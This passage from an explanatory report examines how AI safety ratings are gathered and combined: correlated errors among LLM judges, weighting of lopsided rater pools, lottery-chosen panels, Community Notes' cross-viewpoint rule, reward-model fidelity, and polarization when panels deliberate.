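The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of independent voting, and on three of the tests it did worse than its best member. The second comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge. An organizer would have to find it with a trial set. Kohli acknowledges that panels can still beat the average judge, so a panel remains a reasonable hedge for someone who can't tell which model is best.

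The last column gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the whole panel. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance *v*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For *m* independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

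n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine votes if *r* is 0, and as one vote if *r* is 1, because they then all make the same mistakes. For nine judges to count as two votes, 1 + 8*r* must equal 4.5, so *r* is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Kohli measured that average correlation on RewardBench. On MNLI the average was 0.39, which gives 2.18 votes.

Adding judges barely helps when their errors are this similar. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.39, even unlimited judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, and five already provide 1.96. The formula is exact only for averages. A majority vote can behave somewhat differently, so the simulation is a useful second check.

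Item difficulty alone does not explain the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's mistakes among items that people had found about equally difficult, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Models from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Among more elaborate ways of combining the votes, the best stable method recovered only about a tenth of the lost accuracy on any test.

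Agreement among the models was still informative, but much less so than agreement among independent judges would have been. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Developers have since released stronger models, whose errors may be more or less alike, so anyone using a panel of them should measure *r* again. This takes fairly little work, since Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items with known answers.

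### Human raters trained on one guideline

Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the same data would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. By the formula, that range implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors, so nine of them would be worth roughly four to five and a half votes. The comparison favors people somewhat, since the correct answer on these items is whatever most people said. These people also labeled the items as separate individuals, and workers who share a guideline, a trainer and a set of example answers could have more strongly correlated errors, as the models do.

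| Correlation of errors | 3 raters | 9 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

An invented example shows how training can improve every rater but make the panel less accurate. Suppose nine untrained raters each get 20% of items wrong, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong on only about 2% of items. Now the developer writes a guideline that cuts each rater's error rate to 15%, but it includes one mistaken rule, for instance that any answer mentioning a drug dose is unsafe, which makes all nine raters wrong on the same 10% of items. The majority is now wrong on about 10% of items. The correlation between raters' errors is about 0.63, which makes the nine raters equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

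The usual quality checks would miss this, because the raters now agree more than before. The organizer also can't use agreement as *r* in the formula, since raters who are all correct agree without sharing any errors. The 0.62 between fact-checkers is a correlation of their ratings, so it includes the cases they both got right. To measure *r*, the organizer needs answers from outside the training process, such as verdicts from specialists who never saw the guideline.

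All this assumes that the guideline can be wrong. A shared blind spot matters less when raters only apply the developer's judgment to more cases, because the guideline then largely defines the correct answer. When raters are meant to provide evidence about harm, a shared blind spot means some of that evidence is lost. The policy-trained raters in DIVE may have had such a blind spot.

### When to add an expert, a layperson or a model

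An expert is worth adding when the verdict depends on a fact that the other members can't check in the time they have, such as whether a new claim is true. Given how often the fact-checkers disagreed, two or three experts working separately are much better than one. If they disagree, the organizer learns that the item is uncertain, and would have missed this with a single confident expert.

Laypeople are the better choice for judging how ordinary readers will take an answer or what the public should have to accept. They can also check large numbers of factual items cheaply if the facts are already well known. About ten laypeople per item is a sensible starting point, with experts checking a sample.

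Adding a model to the panel makes sense when there are more items than people can read. Before giving it a vote, the organizer should compare its errors with those of the existing members on a couple of hundred items with known answers. A slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes may add more than the top-ranked one. The organizer should also limit the models' combined vote. Five models that agree can outvote four people, but at the correlation Kohli found on MNLI, the five provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Giving them one or two votes in total would better reflect their contribution.

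Experts need a different kind of limit, because many safety decisions involve both a factual question and a value judgment. Suppose a chatbot explains how to grow a particular bacterium. A microbiologist can say whether the explanation would give someone more help in doing harm than a textbook does. But the microbiologist has no special authority on whether that risk is worth accepting for the sake of students, and the rest of the panel may easily fail to separate the two answers.

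Several signs suggest that lay members are adopting an expert's values along with the facts. They may justify their votes by citing the expert's recommendation without mentioning any fact the expert supplied. Their votes on acceptability may move toward the expert's after a briefing that was supposed to cover only the science. The strongest sign is a verdict that changes when a new expert gives the same factual answers but has different politics. Organizers can make this less likely by asking the expert to answer the factual questions in writing, without a recommendation, before anyone votes on what is acceptable.

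## Combining the ratings: quotas, weights and voting rules

After collecting the ratings, the developer decides whose ratings to use, how much each person's ratings count, and what to do when people disagree about the same response. These decisions can produce lopsided training data even if the pool of raters was well chosen. They can also, within limits, make up for a pool that leans one way.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

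*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied both the raters and the method of combining their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender. They chose a model without safety filters so that some answers would be offensive, and had it answer in several styles, such as that of a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each participant scored five answers on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed 85% of the time.

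The table shows the differences between groups as odds ratios, adjusted for the other traits. A ratio below 1 means the group was less likely to say an answer had the quality. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Group (compared with) | Toxicity | Stereotypical bias | Sensitivity | Emotional awareness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
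| Conservatives (liberals) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.27* | 1.00 |
| Black raters (White raters) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.58* | 1.44* | 1.11 |
| Ages 51–60 (ages 18–30) | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.59* |

The first figure, an odds ratio of 0.82, implies that if 30% of women call an answer toxic, about 26% of men do. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, which makes the gap sound larger than it is.

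Political orientation predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness but not of toxicity. Only 19% of participants placed themselves on the conservative side, and the margin of error on the 0.94 estimate for toxicity runs from about 0.8 to 1.1. That range includes a political gap as large as the one between men and women, so the result doesn't show that liberals and conservatives agree about toxicity.

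Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Both groups supplied the same number of ratings in each comparison.

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 4.9 percentage points, and training on White raters' instead of Black raters' raised it by 4.6 points. Each effect was limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

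These headcount effects carried through to a model's behavior, but they are fairly small given that each model was trained on feedback from only one side. A developer who moves a rater pool from 60% liberal to 50% should expect a much smaller effect.

### Whose standards the scorer shares

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced all of these scores. If it rates emotional awareness similarly to liberal or White raters, models trained on those raters' feedback will score higher for that reason alone.

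Suppose liberals would call 60% of the liberal-trained model's answers and 55% of the conservative-trained model's answers emotionally aware, while conservatives would reverse those percentages. Scoring the same answers, a scorer with liberal standards would put the liberal-trained model 5 points ahead, and one with conservative standards would put it 5 points behind.

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, the true figure could be from about 75% to 95%. They did not check whether its scores were closer to one group's judgments than another's, which matters more here. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a group's ratings change a model, but poor evidence that liberal or White raters make a model more emotionally aware. Testing that would require liberals and conservatives to score both models'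 answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

How the ratings were combined made a bigger difference than who gave them. Ali and colleagues combined the full set of toxicity ratings in five ways, fine-tuned models on the results, and compared each with the same model before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
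| Every rating, with disagreements left in | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's score, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. A scorer that favors one group is also less of a concern here because all five methods started from the same raters.

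Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data can't be the main reason majority voting did badly, because averaging also leaves one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. It may explain some of the result, since keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of 1,761 answers and requiring unanimity leaves only about 250 labels.

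A likelier reason is that majority voting hardly works with three raters and a five-point scale. The three will often choose three different points, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. The "majority" label is then one randomly chosen rater's score, which would explain why majority voting gave nearly the same result as picking a rater at random. Even a real majority vote discards information. If two people choose "strongly disagree" and the third "strongly agree", the label is the same as if all three had strongly disagreed.

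The experiment is therefore a strong argument against taking the majority of three scores on a five-point scale, and a weaker one against majority votes by larger panels on yes-or-no questions. It also supports asking raters for graded answers. When the researchers reduced the scale to two points, the fall in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198, even though they kept every remaining rating.

### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

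Developers can also control the mix by selecting among the raters they already have. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) introduce DemPO, a method based on sortition, the lottery under quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose members. They applied it to PRISM, a public dataset with demographic data on raters from many countries who talked with chatbots and scored the replies. After cleaning, the dataset had 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons.

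Sana and colleagues first set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with targets based on the US adult population. A panel could miss each target by up to a tenth, so a group that makes up 20% of adults could fill 18% to 22% of the places. The largest panel that met every quota had 145 members.

A lottery then selects the panel. Many sets of 145 people satisfy the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each set a probability of selection. It sets these probabilities so that the lowest chance any rater has of being chosen is as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. Raters who are identical on all seven attributes get the same chance. Raters from groups that are scarce in the pool tend to get a high chance, because most valid panels need them.

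The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one set of 145 people and trained only on those people's comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept everyone but weighted each rater by their probability of being drawn, so a rater with a 40% chance counted four times as much as one with a 10% chance.

Both versions use the DPO loss, a number that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is

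loss = −log σ(β(*m* − *m*₀))

Here *m* is the log probability that the model gives the preferred response minus the log probability that it gives the rejected one, and *m*₀ is the same difference before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the model favors the preferred response more than it did before training.

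Let *L*ᵢ be the average loss over rater *i*'s comparisons, and πᵢ that rater's chance of being drawn. Then

Hard Panel loss = (1/145) × the sum of *L*ᵢ over the 145 panel members

Soft Panel loss = (1/145) × the sum of πᵢ*L*ᵢ over all 1,394 raters

Averaging within each rater first prevents people who made many comparisons from dominating. Every panel has 145 members, so the chances πᵢ add up to 145. The Soft Panel loss is therefore exactly the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might have drawn.

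Sana and colleagues tested the results against a list of 75 rules for AI behavior that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. They had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each rule and then rank five models' answers by how well they followed the rule. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. "US subset" is a representative US sample that PRISM's creators had already marked.

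| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel model did so only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

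Better representation is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two panels. Both are designed to have the same mix of people, and they differ only in that the Hard Panel is a single draw while the Soft Panel averages over all possible draws. If the mix were the main reason for the improvement, the Soft Panel should have done about as well. The people drawn for the Hard Panel may have happened to suit the test, or the model may have learned more from repeated passes over a small dataset. Sana and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility by shortening the Hard Panel's training, and the ranking did not change. But they drew only one panel and never compared it with 145 people picked at random without quotas. Their margins of error reflect variation between rankings but not chance differences in who was drawn.

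The Soft Panel's small advantage is the safer estimate of how much representation contributed. Even that estimate may be too high, because the unweighted model also lacked the adjustment for people who made many comparisons.

The panel was also less representative than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the US, so most of the people representing American adults were in Britain and elsewhere. None of the seven quotas could cover ideology, because PRISM does not record raters' politics. If 70% of the people in every demographic category of a pool are liberal, a panel of 145 that matches the census perfectly will still typically include about 100 liberals.

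### Weighting a pool that leans one way

A developer who knows raters' politics can weight their ratings directly. Suppose a pool has 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, and the developer wants the two camps to count equally. Each person's weight is their camp's target share divided by its actual share, which is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for a liberal and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for a conservative. If 80% of the liberals and 20% of the conservatives flag a response, the flagged share is 62% without weights and 50% with them.

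Unequal weights make the result less precise because it depends more on fewer people. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted votes that would be as precise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (70 × 0.71² + 30 × 1.67²) ≈ 84

Weighting a pool of 100 people to remove a 70–30 imbalance keeps the information of about 84 equal votes, which is a modest loss. When two camps get equal shares of the total weight, the formula for the equivalent number of equal votes simplifies to 4*np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the size of the pool and *p* is one camp's share of it. The loss rises steeply as the pool becomes more lopsided. A 90–10 pool of 100 people keeps the information of 36 votes, and a 95–5 pool keeps that of 19. These figures assume independent votes, and correlated errors reduce them further.

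The developer could also balance the pool by dropping 40 liberals at random, but that leaves 60 votes. Weighting is better than discarding ratings already paid for. Recruiting 40 more conservatives is better still, since it gives 140 equal votes.

Weighting can't make the 30 conservatives typical of conservatives in general. If most of them signed up because they are unusually interested in technology, weighting gives their enthusiasm for technology more influence.

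Weights can also let a minority of raters overrule the majority when only a few vote on each item. If one conservative and two liberals judge a response, the conservative's weight of 1.67 exceeds the liberals' combined 1.43. About 45% of random panels of three from this pool would have that make-up. It is safer to apply the weights during training, as the Soft Panel does, or to averages over many raters.

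### What each rule does with a divided pool

Two responses with the same number of flags can deserve different treatment. In the next table, 62 of the 100 raters flag each response, but the camps disagree about response A and mostly agree about response B.

| Rule | Response A: 56 of 70 liberals and 6 of 30 conservatives flag it | Response B: 44 of 70 liberals and 18 of 30 conservatives flag it |
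|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Simple average | 62% unsafe | 62% unsafe |
| Average weighted to equal camps | 50% unsafe | 61% unsafe |
| Every rating kept | 62 flags and 38 passes | 62 flags and 38 passes |
| Jury of six liberals and six conservatives | About 6 flags out of 12 | About 7 flags out of 12 |
| Majority needed in both camps | Not flagged | Unsafe |

Majority voting and simple averaging hide the division over response A. Keeping every rating preserves it only if the developer also records who gave each one. An ordinary reward model has no data on who the raters were, so it would learn from either set of ratings that 62% of people object.

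Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to use that missing information. A model first learns to predict how individual raters would label an item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives, and combines the predicted labels of raters who fit that description. The developer has to state whose views count, and can change the mix without collecting new ratings. The method's weak point is its predictions, since Orlikowski and colleagues found that a demographic profile barely helps to predict how someone will rate items if the model has not seen their earlier ratings. A simulated jury is therefore credible only if its jurors are real raters who have each labelled many items.

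The right rule depends on the raters' role. If they are applying the developer's own standard, a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove individual mistakes. If they represent the public, the weighted average comes closer to giving each group influence in proportion to its share of the population. If they are providing evidence about who might be hurt, the developer should keep each group's ratings separate, because a combined figure can hide a small group's objection.

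### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

X has tested the rule in the table's last row on a large scale in Community Notes, its feature that lets users correct misleading posts. X originally published a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. In February 2022, it switched to a rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

The rule starts from a formula that predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

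predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

The term μ is the general level of ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the system infers from who has tended to agree with whom. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main version of the rule requires *i*ₙ to be at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

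Suppose μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, and each rater is at either +0.7 or −0.7 on the scale. Everyone at +0.7 rates a note 1, and everyone at −0.7 rates it 0. Then 0.4 + *i*ₙ + 0.7*f*ₙ = 1 and 0.4 + *i*ₙ − 0.7*f*ₙ = 0, so *i*ₙ is 0.1 and *f*ₙ is about 0.71, and the note fails both tests. Adding a thousand more supporters at +0.7 would not change these equations. A note that both sides rate 0.9 on average gets *i*ₙ = 0.5 and *f*ₙ = 0, and passes both tests.

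That example leaves out a safeguard. To avoid publishing notes on little evidence, the system pulls *i*ₙ toward zero when a note has few ratings. In Laprevotte's simplified version, the raw score of a note with *k* ratings is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 8.97). A note with a raw score of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with a raw score of 0.6 needs 18.

This makes the rule slow, and few notes pass it. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or about 11%. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the 0.40 test and found that a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this position, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Notes therefore often go unpublished because too few people rate them, rather than because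 the camps disagree. More writers won't solve this, because people still have to rate the notes. Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. On the same data, this would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen users rated the additions about as favorably as the notes that only X's rule accepted (86% helpful in both cases). In simulations of the proposal, a single established account could block 6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24% under X's rule. But five accounts working together could get 18% of their chosen notes published, up from 4%.

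The switch in 2022 may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before it with the seven months after. Raters' inferred viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who took part in both periods. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions followed the division between camps less closely. A banner had told raters that the majority no longer decided, so some may have adjusted to the new rule. However, the platform changed in other ways during those months, and the rule was not randomly assigned.

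The evidence that the new rule selects better notes is weak. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could be due to chance. The new rule also settled the status of fewer notes, as expected from a stricter test.

Meta has adopted a version of the system, with similar results. After a year and a half in the US, Meta's version had 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 notes (Mündges, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026). On Instagram, notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, according to *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Meta's Oversight Board has urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes (The Straits Times, *Oversight board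 asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

The main lesson for AI ratings is to plan for disagreement between the camps. Community Notes can publish nothing when they disagree, but a chatbot has to respond somehow. If the developer blocks a response only when both camps rate it unsafe, every disputed response gets through. Requiring both camps to rate a response safe would instead block every disputed one. That stricter rule may suit instructions for dangerous chemistry, but it would leave a chatbot able to say very little about politics.

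The rule also protects against only one kind of division. X limits viewpoint to a single dimension "to avoid overfitting", as *Two Fault Lines* notes, and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, a note that pleases both political camps but offends most older users could still pass. A developer who borrows the formula should check that it finds the dimension that matters for the task.

### What reaches the reward model

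A reward model may not reproduce the ratings it is trained on, however carefully the developer combines them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model whose training data included 160,800 human choices between pairs of responses. In 26% of the pairs, the trained model gave the rejected response the higher score. In 8%, the model had scored the chosen response higher before training on these choices but scored it lower afterward.

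The model learned the broad aims of the data. Before this training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other features being equal, and afterward it scored 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, which still gave well-written answers an advantage that nobody had intended.

Some of the failures probably reflect bad labels rather than a bad model. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of the same pairs matched the human choice in 86% of those the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. A reward model may also fail to reproduce unusual preferences, including those of small groups. The public dataset doesn't identify its raters, so it can't be used to check whether this affected some people's choices more than others'. The 26% gives developers a reason to measure their own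 models, but their results may differ because this reward model was small and is now old.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) studied whose opinions reward models favor. She had seven open models score each possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' scores most closely matched the answers of Southerners and people with less formal education, and were further from those of some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

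This may not mean that the models share Southerners' outlook. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will produce nearly even percentages, which will look most like those of an evenly divided group. Elle's results also don't connect the models' opinions to the people who rated their training data. She tried telling the models, in three ways, to answer as a member of a particular group, but this did not reliably bring their scores closer to that group's real opinions. A developer who lacks conservative raters therefore can't expect to make up for their absence by adding a line to the reward model's prompt. Most of her data date from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

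Raters' traits might also reach a model through material unrelated to those traits. A similar effect can occur between models. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model could acquire another's preference for owls from training data that consisted only of numbers the other had generated. If raters' choices work the same way, a pool that judges only recipes and travel tips could still shift a model's political leanings.

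A small test with PRISM found no reliable sign of this. The researchers took about 600 preferences each from raters in the US, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations on neutral subjects, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set. They then had the four models answer questions from international opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of people in each country. On a 100-point scale of similarity, the US and British models were about 2 points closer to their own country's opinions than to the other countries', but the Chilean and Mexican models were further from theirs, and all four differences could be due to chance. The models also differed slightly in style, with more colons in the US version, but a classifier could tell the US model's text from the British model's only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

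The test could easily have missed a weak effect, because the models had only half a billion parameters and there were so few preferences. It also compared countries rather than political camps. So far, the evidence that a group's ratings change a model comes from cases where raters judged the same quality that changed, as in the experiments by Ali and colleagues. Developers with a limited budget should first balance their rater pools for material where raters directly judge the quality the developers want to influence.

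## Deciding whether members should discuss before they judge

Discussion changes members' judgments, whereas weights and voting rules only combine them, so an organizer has to decide whether members should talk before giving their final judgments. Rater pools usually skip discussion because meetings cost money. A board can hardly avoid it, but whoever runs one can still decide what members read beforehand, who speaks when, and whether anyone votes before the discussion.

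The main worry about discussion is group polarization, which can turn a one-sided panel's mild preference into a strong one. Several experiments have found it, though discussion can also have the opposite effect. The result seems to depend a lot on how the organizer runs the meeting.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 people in Colorado and put them in ten groups of about six. Five groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and five from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each person first gave an anonymous opinion on a treaty to limit global warming, on affirmative action, and on civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups then discussed each issue for about 15 minutes, and members gave their opinions anonymously again.

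The liberals became more liberal on all three questions and the conservatives more conservative. Many conservatives who had been neutral about the climate treaty ended up strongly against it. Members of the same group also came to agree with one another more, even as the two cities moved further apart.

The experiment had only ten groups, and people who share a conversation are not independent observations. The researchers also had no mixed groups for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that mixed groups would have done better than one-sided ones. But the shift was in the predicted direction on every question in both cities, after only 15 minutes of talk.

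### Juries that raised the award

*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports an earlier and much larger experiment, with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service in over 500 mock juries. They were asked how severely to punish a company whose conduct had injured someone. Jurors recorded a private judgment before the jury discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. Some used a punishment scale from 0 to 8, and others named a sum in dollars.

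On the scale, juries tended to move further in the direction they initially favored, whether toward lighter or heavier punishment. In dollars, juries' awards were systematically higher than the figure their median juror had privately written down beforehand. In 27% of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest of the members' private figures.

Schkade and his coauthors attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award tend to beat arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a higher award can say that the company will barely notice a small one, and jurors who want a lower award have no equally forceful reply. If that is right, mixing the jury would do little to prevent the rise, because arguments for a higher award have the advantage whoever makes them.

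AI reviewers may face a similar asymmetry. "Someone could die" is easier to say in a meeting than "several thousand students would lose a useful answer", so discussion might make even a well-mixed panel stricter. Nobody has measured this for AI outputs, but an organizer can check by asking members to judge privately before and after they talk. A board that sets penalties, such as the length of a suspension, should probably also use a scale with a maximum, since dollar awards have no upper limit to keep them from rising.

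### A one-sided stock of arguments, and the wish to stand well

*Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) sets out the two main explanations for polarization. One is that a group can only discuss the arguments its members know. If most members lean one way, most of their arguments will too, and each member will hear more new reasons for the group's original view than against it.

Discussion can strengthen the view members already hold even when everyone reasons well. Suppose six people each know two reasons to call a response unsafe and one reason to call it safe. All eighteen reasons are different, and each shifts a person's log odds by 0.4. Before discussion, each member has a net 0.4 in favor of "unsafe", or about 60% confidence. After they share their reasons, everyone knows twelve reasons for "unsafe" and six for "safe", so the net is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and everyone is 92% confident.

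Nobody in this example has made a mistake, but the group has heard a lopsided sample of the reasons. Six people whose reasons leaned equally far the other way would become 92% confident that the same response was safe. If all twelve people met, they would have eighteen reasons on each side and end at 50% confidence.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want to keep a good reputation in the group and a good opinion of themselves. A reviewer who takes pride in being more careful than most may find that the others are just as careful, and adopt a stricter view to stay ahead. Members can shift in this way without hearing any new arguments, just by learning where the others stand.

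These explanations call for different precautions. A secret ballot reduces the pressure to impress colleagues but can't supply arguments that nobody raised. In Colorado, people's opinions shifted even when they gave them anonymously, so they weren't only trying to impress one another. The shift could have come from hearing mostly one side's arguments or from privately wanting to compare well with the other members.

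Sunstein adds that groups shift further if their members start out extreme, share a strong identity such as a party affiliation, or meet regularly without hearing from the other side. A standing board drawn from one camp could easily meet all three conditions. Strangers who meet once to discuss a single chatbot answer should be at much lower risk.

He also gives a reason to let like-minded people talk among themselves. Mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members, who may never develop their case if they speak only in mixed company. For example, an organizer could let recruits with experience of online abuse meet separately before the full panel does. They might work out what bothers them about a response and how to explain it. The full panel then has to hear them, or the separate meeting will produce another one-sided group.

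### Eighty studies, evenly split

Deliberative polls were already an exception to the pattern when Sunstein wrote his essay. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin, organizers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Sunstein acknowledged that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the briefing materials, which present competing claims on each issue.

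*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 studies that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found that it reduced polarization. The results differed greatly between kinds of study.

| Kind of study | Number of studies | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased | No conclusive effect |
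|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided groups | 11 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% | 19% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Published in political science | 39 | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| Published in social psychology | 19 | 58% | 16% | 26% |

Mixing the group and adding a facilitator may prevent polarization, but we can't use the table to separate the effects of the two, because political scientists tend to use mixed groups, facilitators and briefings together, while psychologists often study short, unguided conversations. Researchers in each field may also be more likely to publish what their field expects. Caluwaerts and colleagues raise the possibility that facilitators reveal the result the researchers hope for.

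A bigger difficulty is that these studies define "polarization" differently. Some researchers use it for a whole group moving toward one extreme, and others for a group splitting into opposing camps. The Colorado groups would count as polarizing by the first definition but as becoming less polarized by the second, since their members ended up closer together. A tally of studies that mixes these definitions is little help in estimating the size of any effect. Also, 71 of the 80 studies measured opinions only right after the discussion.

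The review also leaves open whether good procedure can keep a one-sided group from polarizing. It quotes a 2019 argument by John Dryzek and his coauthors that even groups of like-minded partisans become less extreme "in deliberative conditions". Seven of the eleven studies with only one-sided groups found increased polarization, but the review does not report how many of the seven had a facilitator or a balanced briefing. Organizers would be wise to both mix a panel and moderate it if they can.

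### Meta's Community Forums

In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two deliberative polls that Meta ran on its own products, a 2023 forum on generative AI and an earlier one on the metaverse, its planned virtual world. Polling firms recruited the participants, and the organizers randomly assigned them to deliberate or to a control group that answered the two surveys without deliberating.

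Those who deliberated began by reading a summary of the arguments for and against each proposal. They then joined randomly assigned video rooms, typically of 5 to 12 people. Software displayed a queue of speakers and limited each turn to 45 seconds, and the group could vote to move on to the next item. Afterward, participants wrote and ranked questions for a panel of experts. Each person could attend up to four sessions before answering the survey again.

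| | 2022 forum, on the metaverse | 2023 forum, on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People who only answered surveys | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Countries | 32 | 4 |
| Opinion questions | 71 | 44 |
| Questions on which opinions spread out, after deliberation | 28 | 4 |
| Questions on which opinions spread out, surveys only | 2 | 1 |
| Typical rank correlation between surveys, after deliberation | 0.248 | 0.327 |
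| Typical rank correlation between surveys, surveys only | 0.296 | 0.385 |

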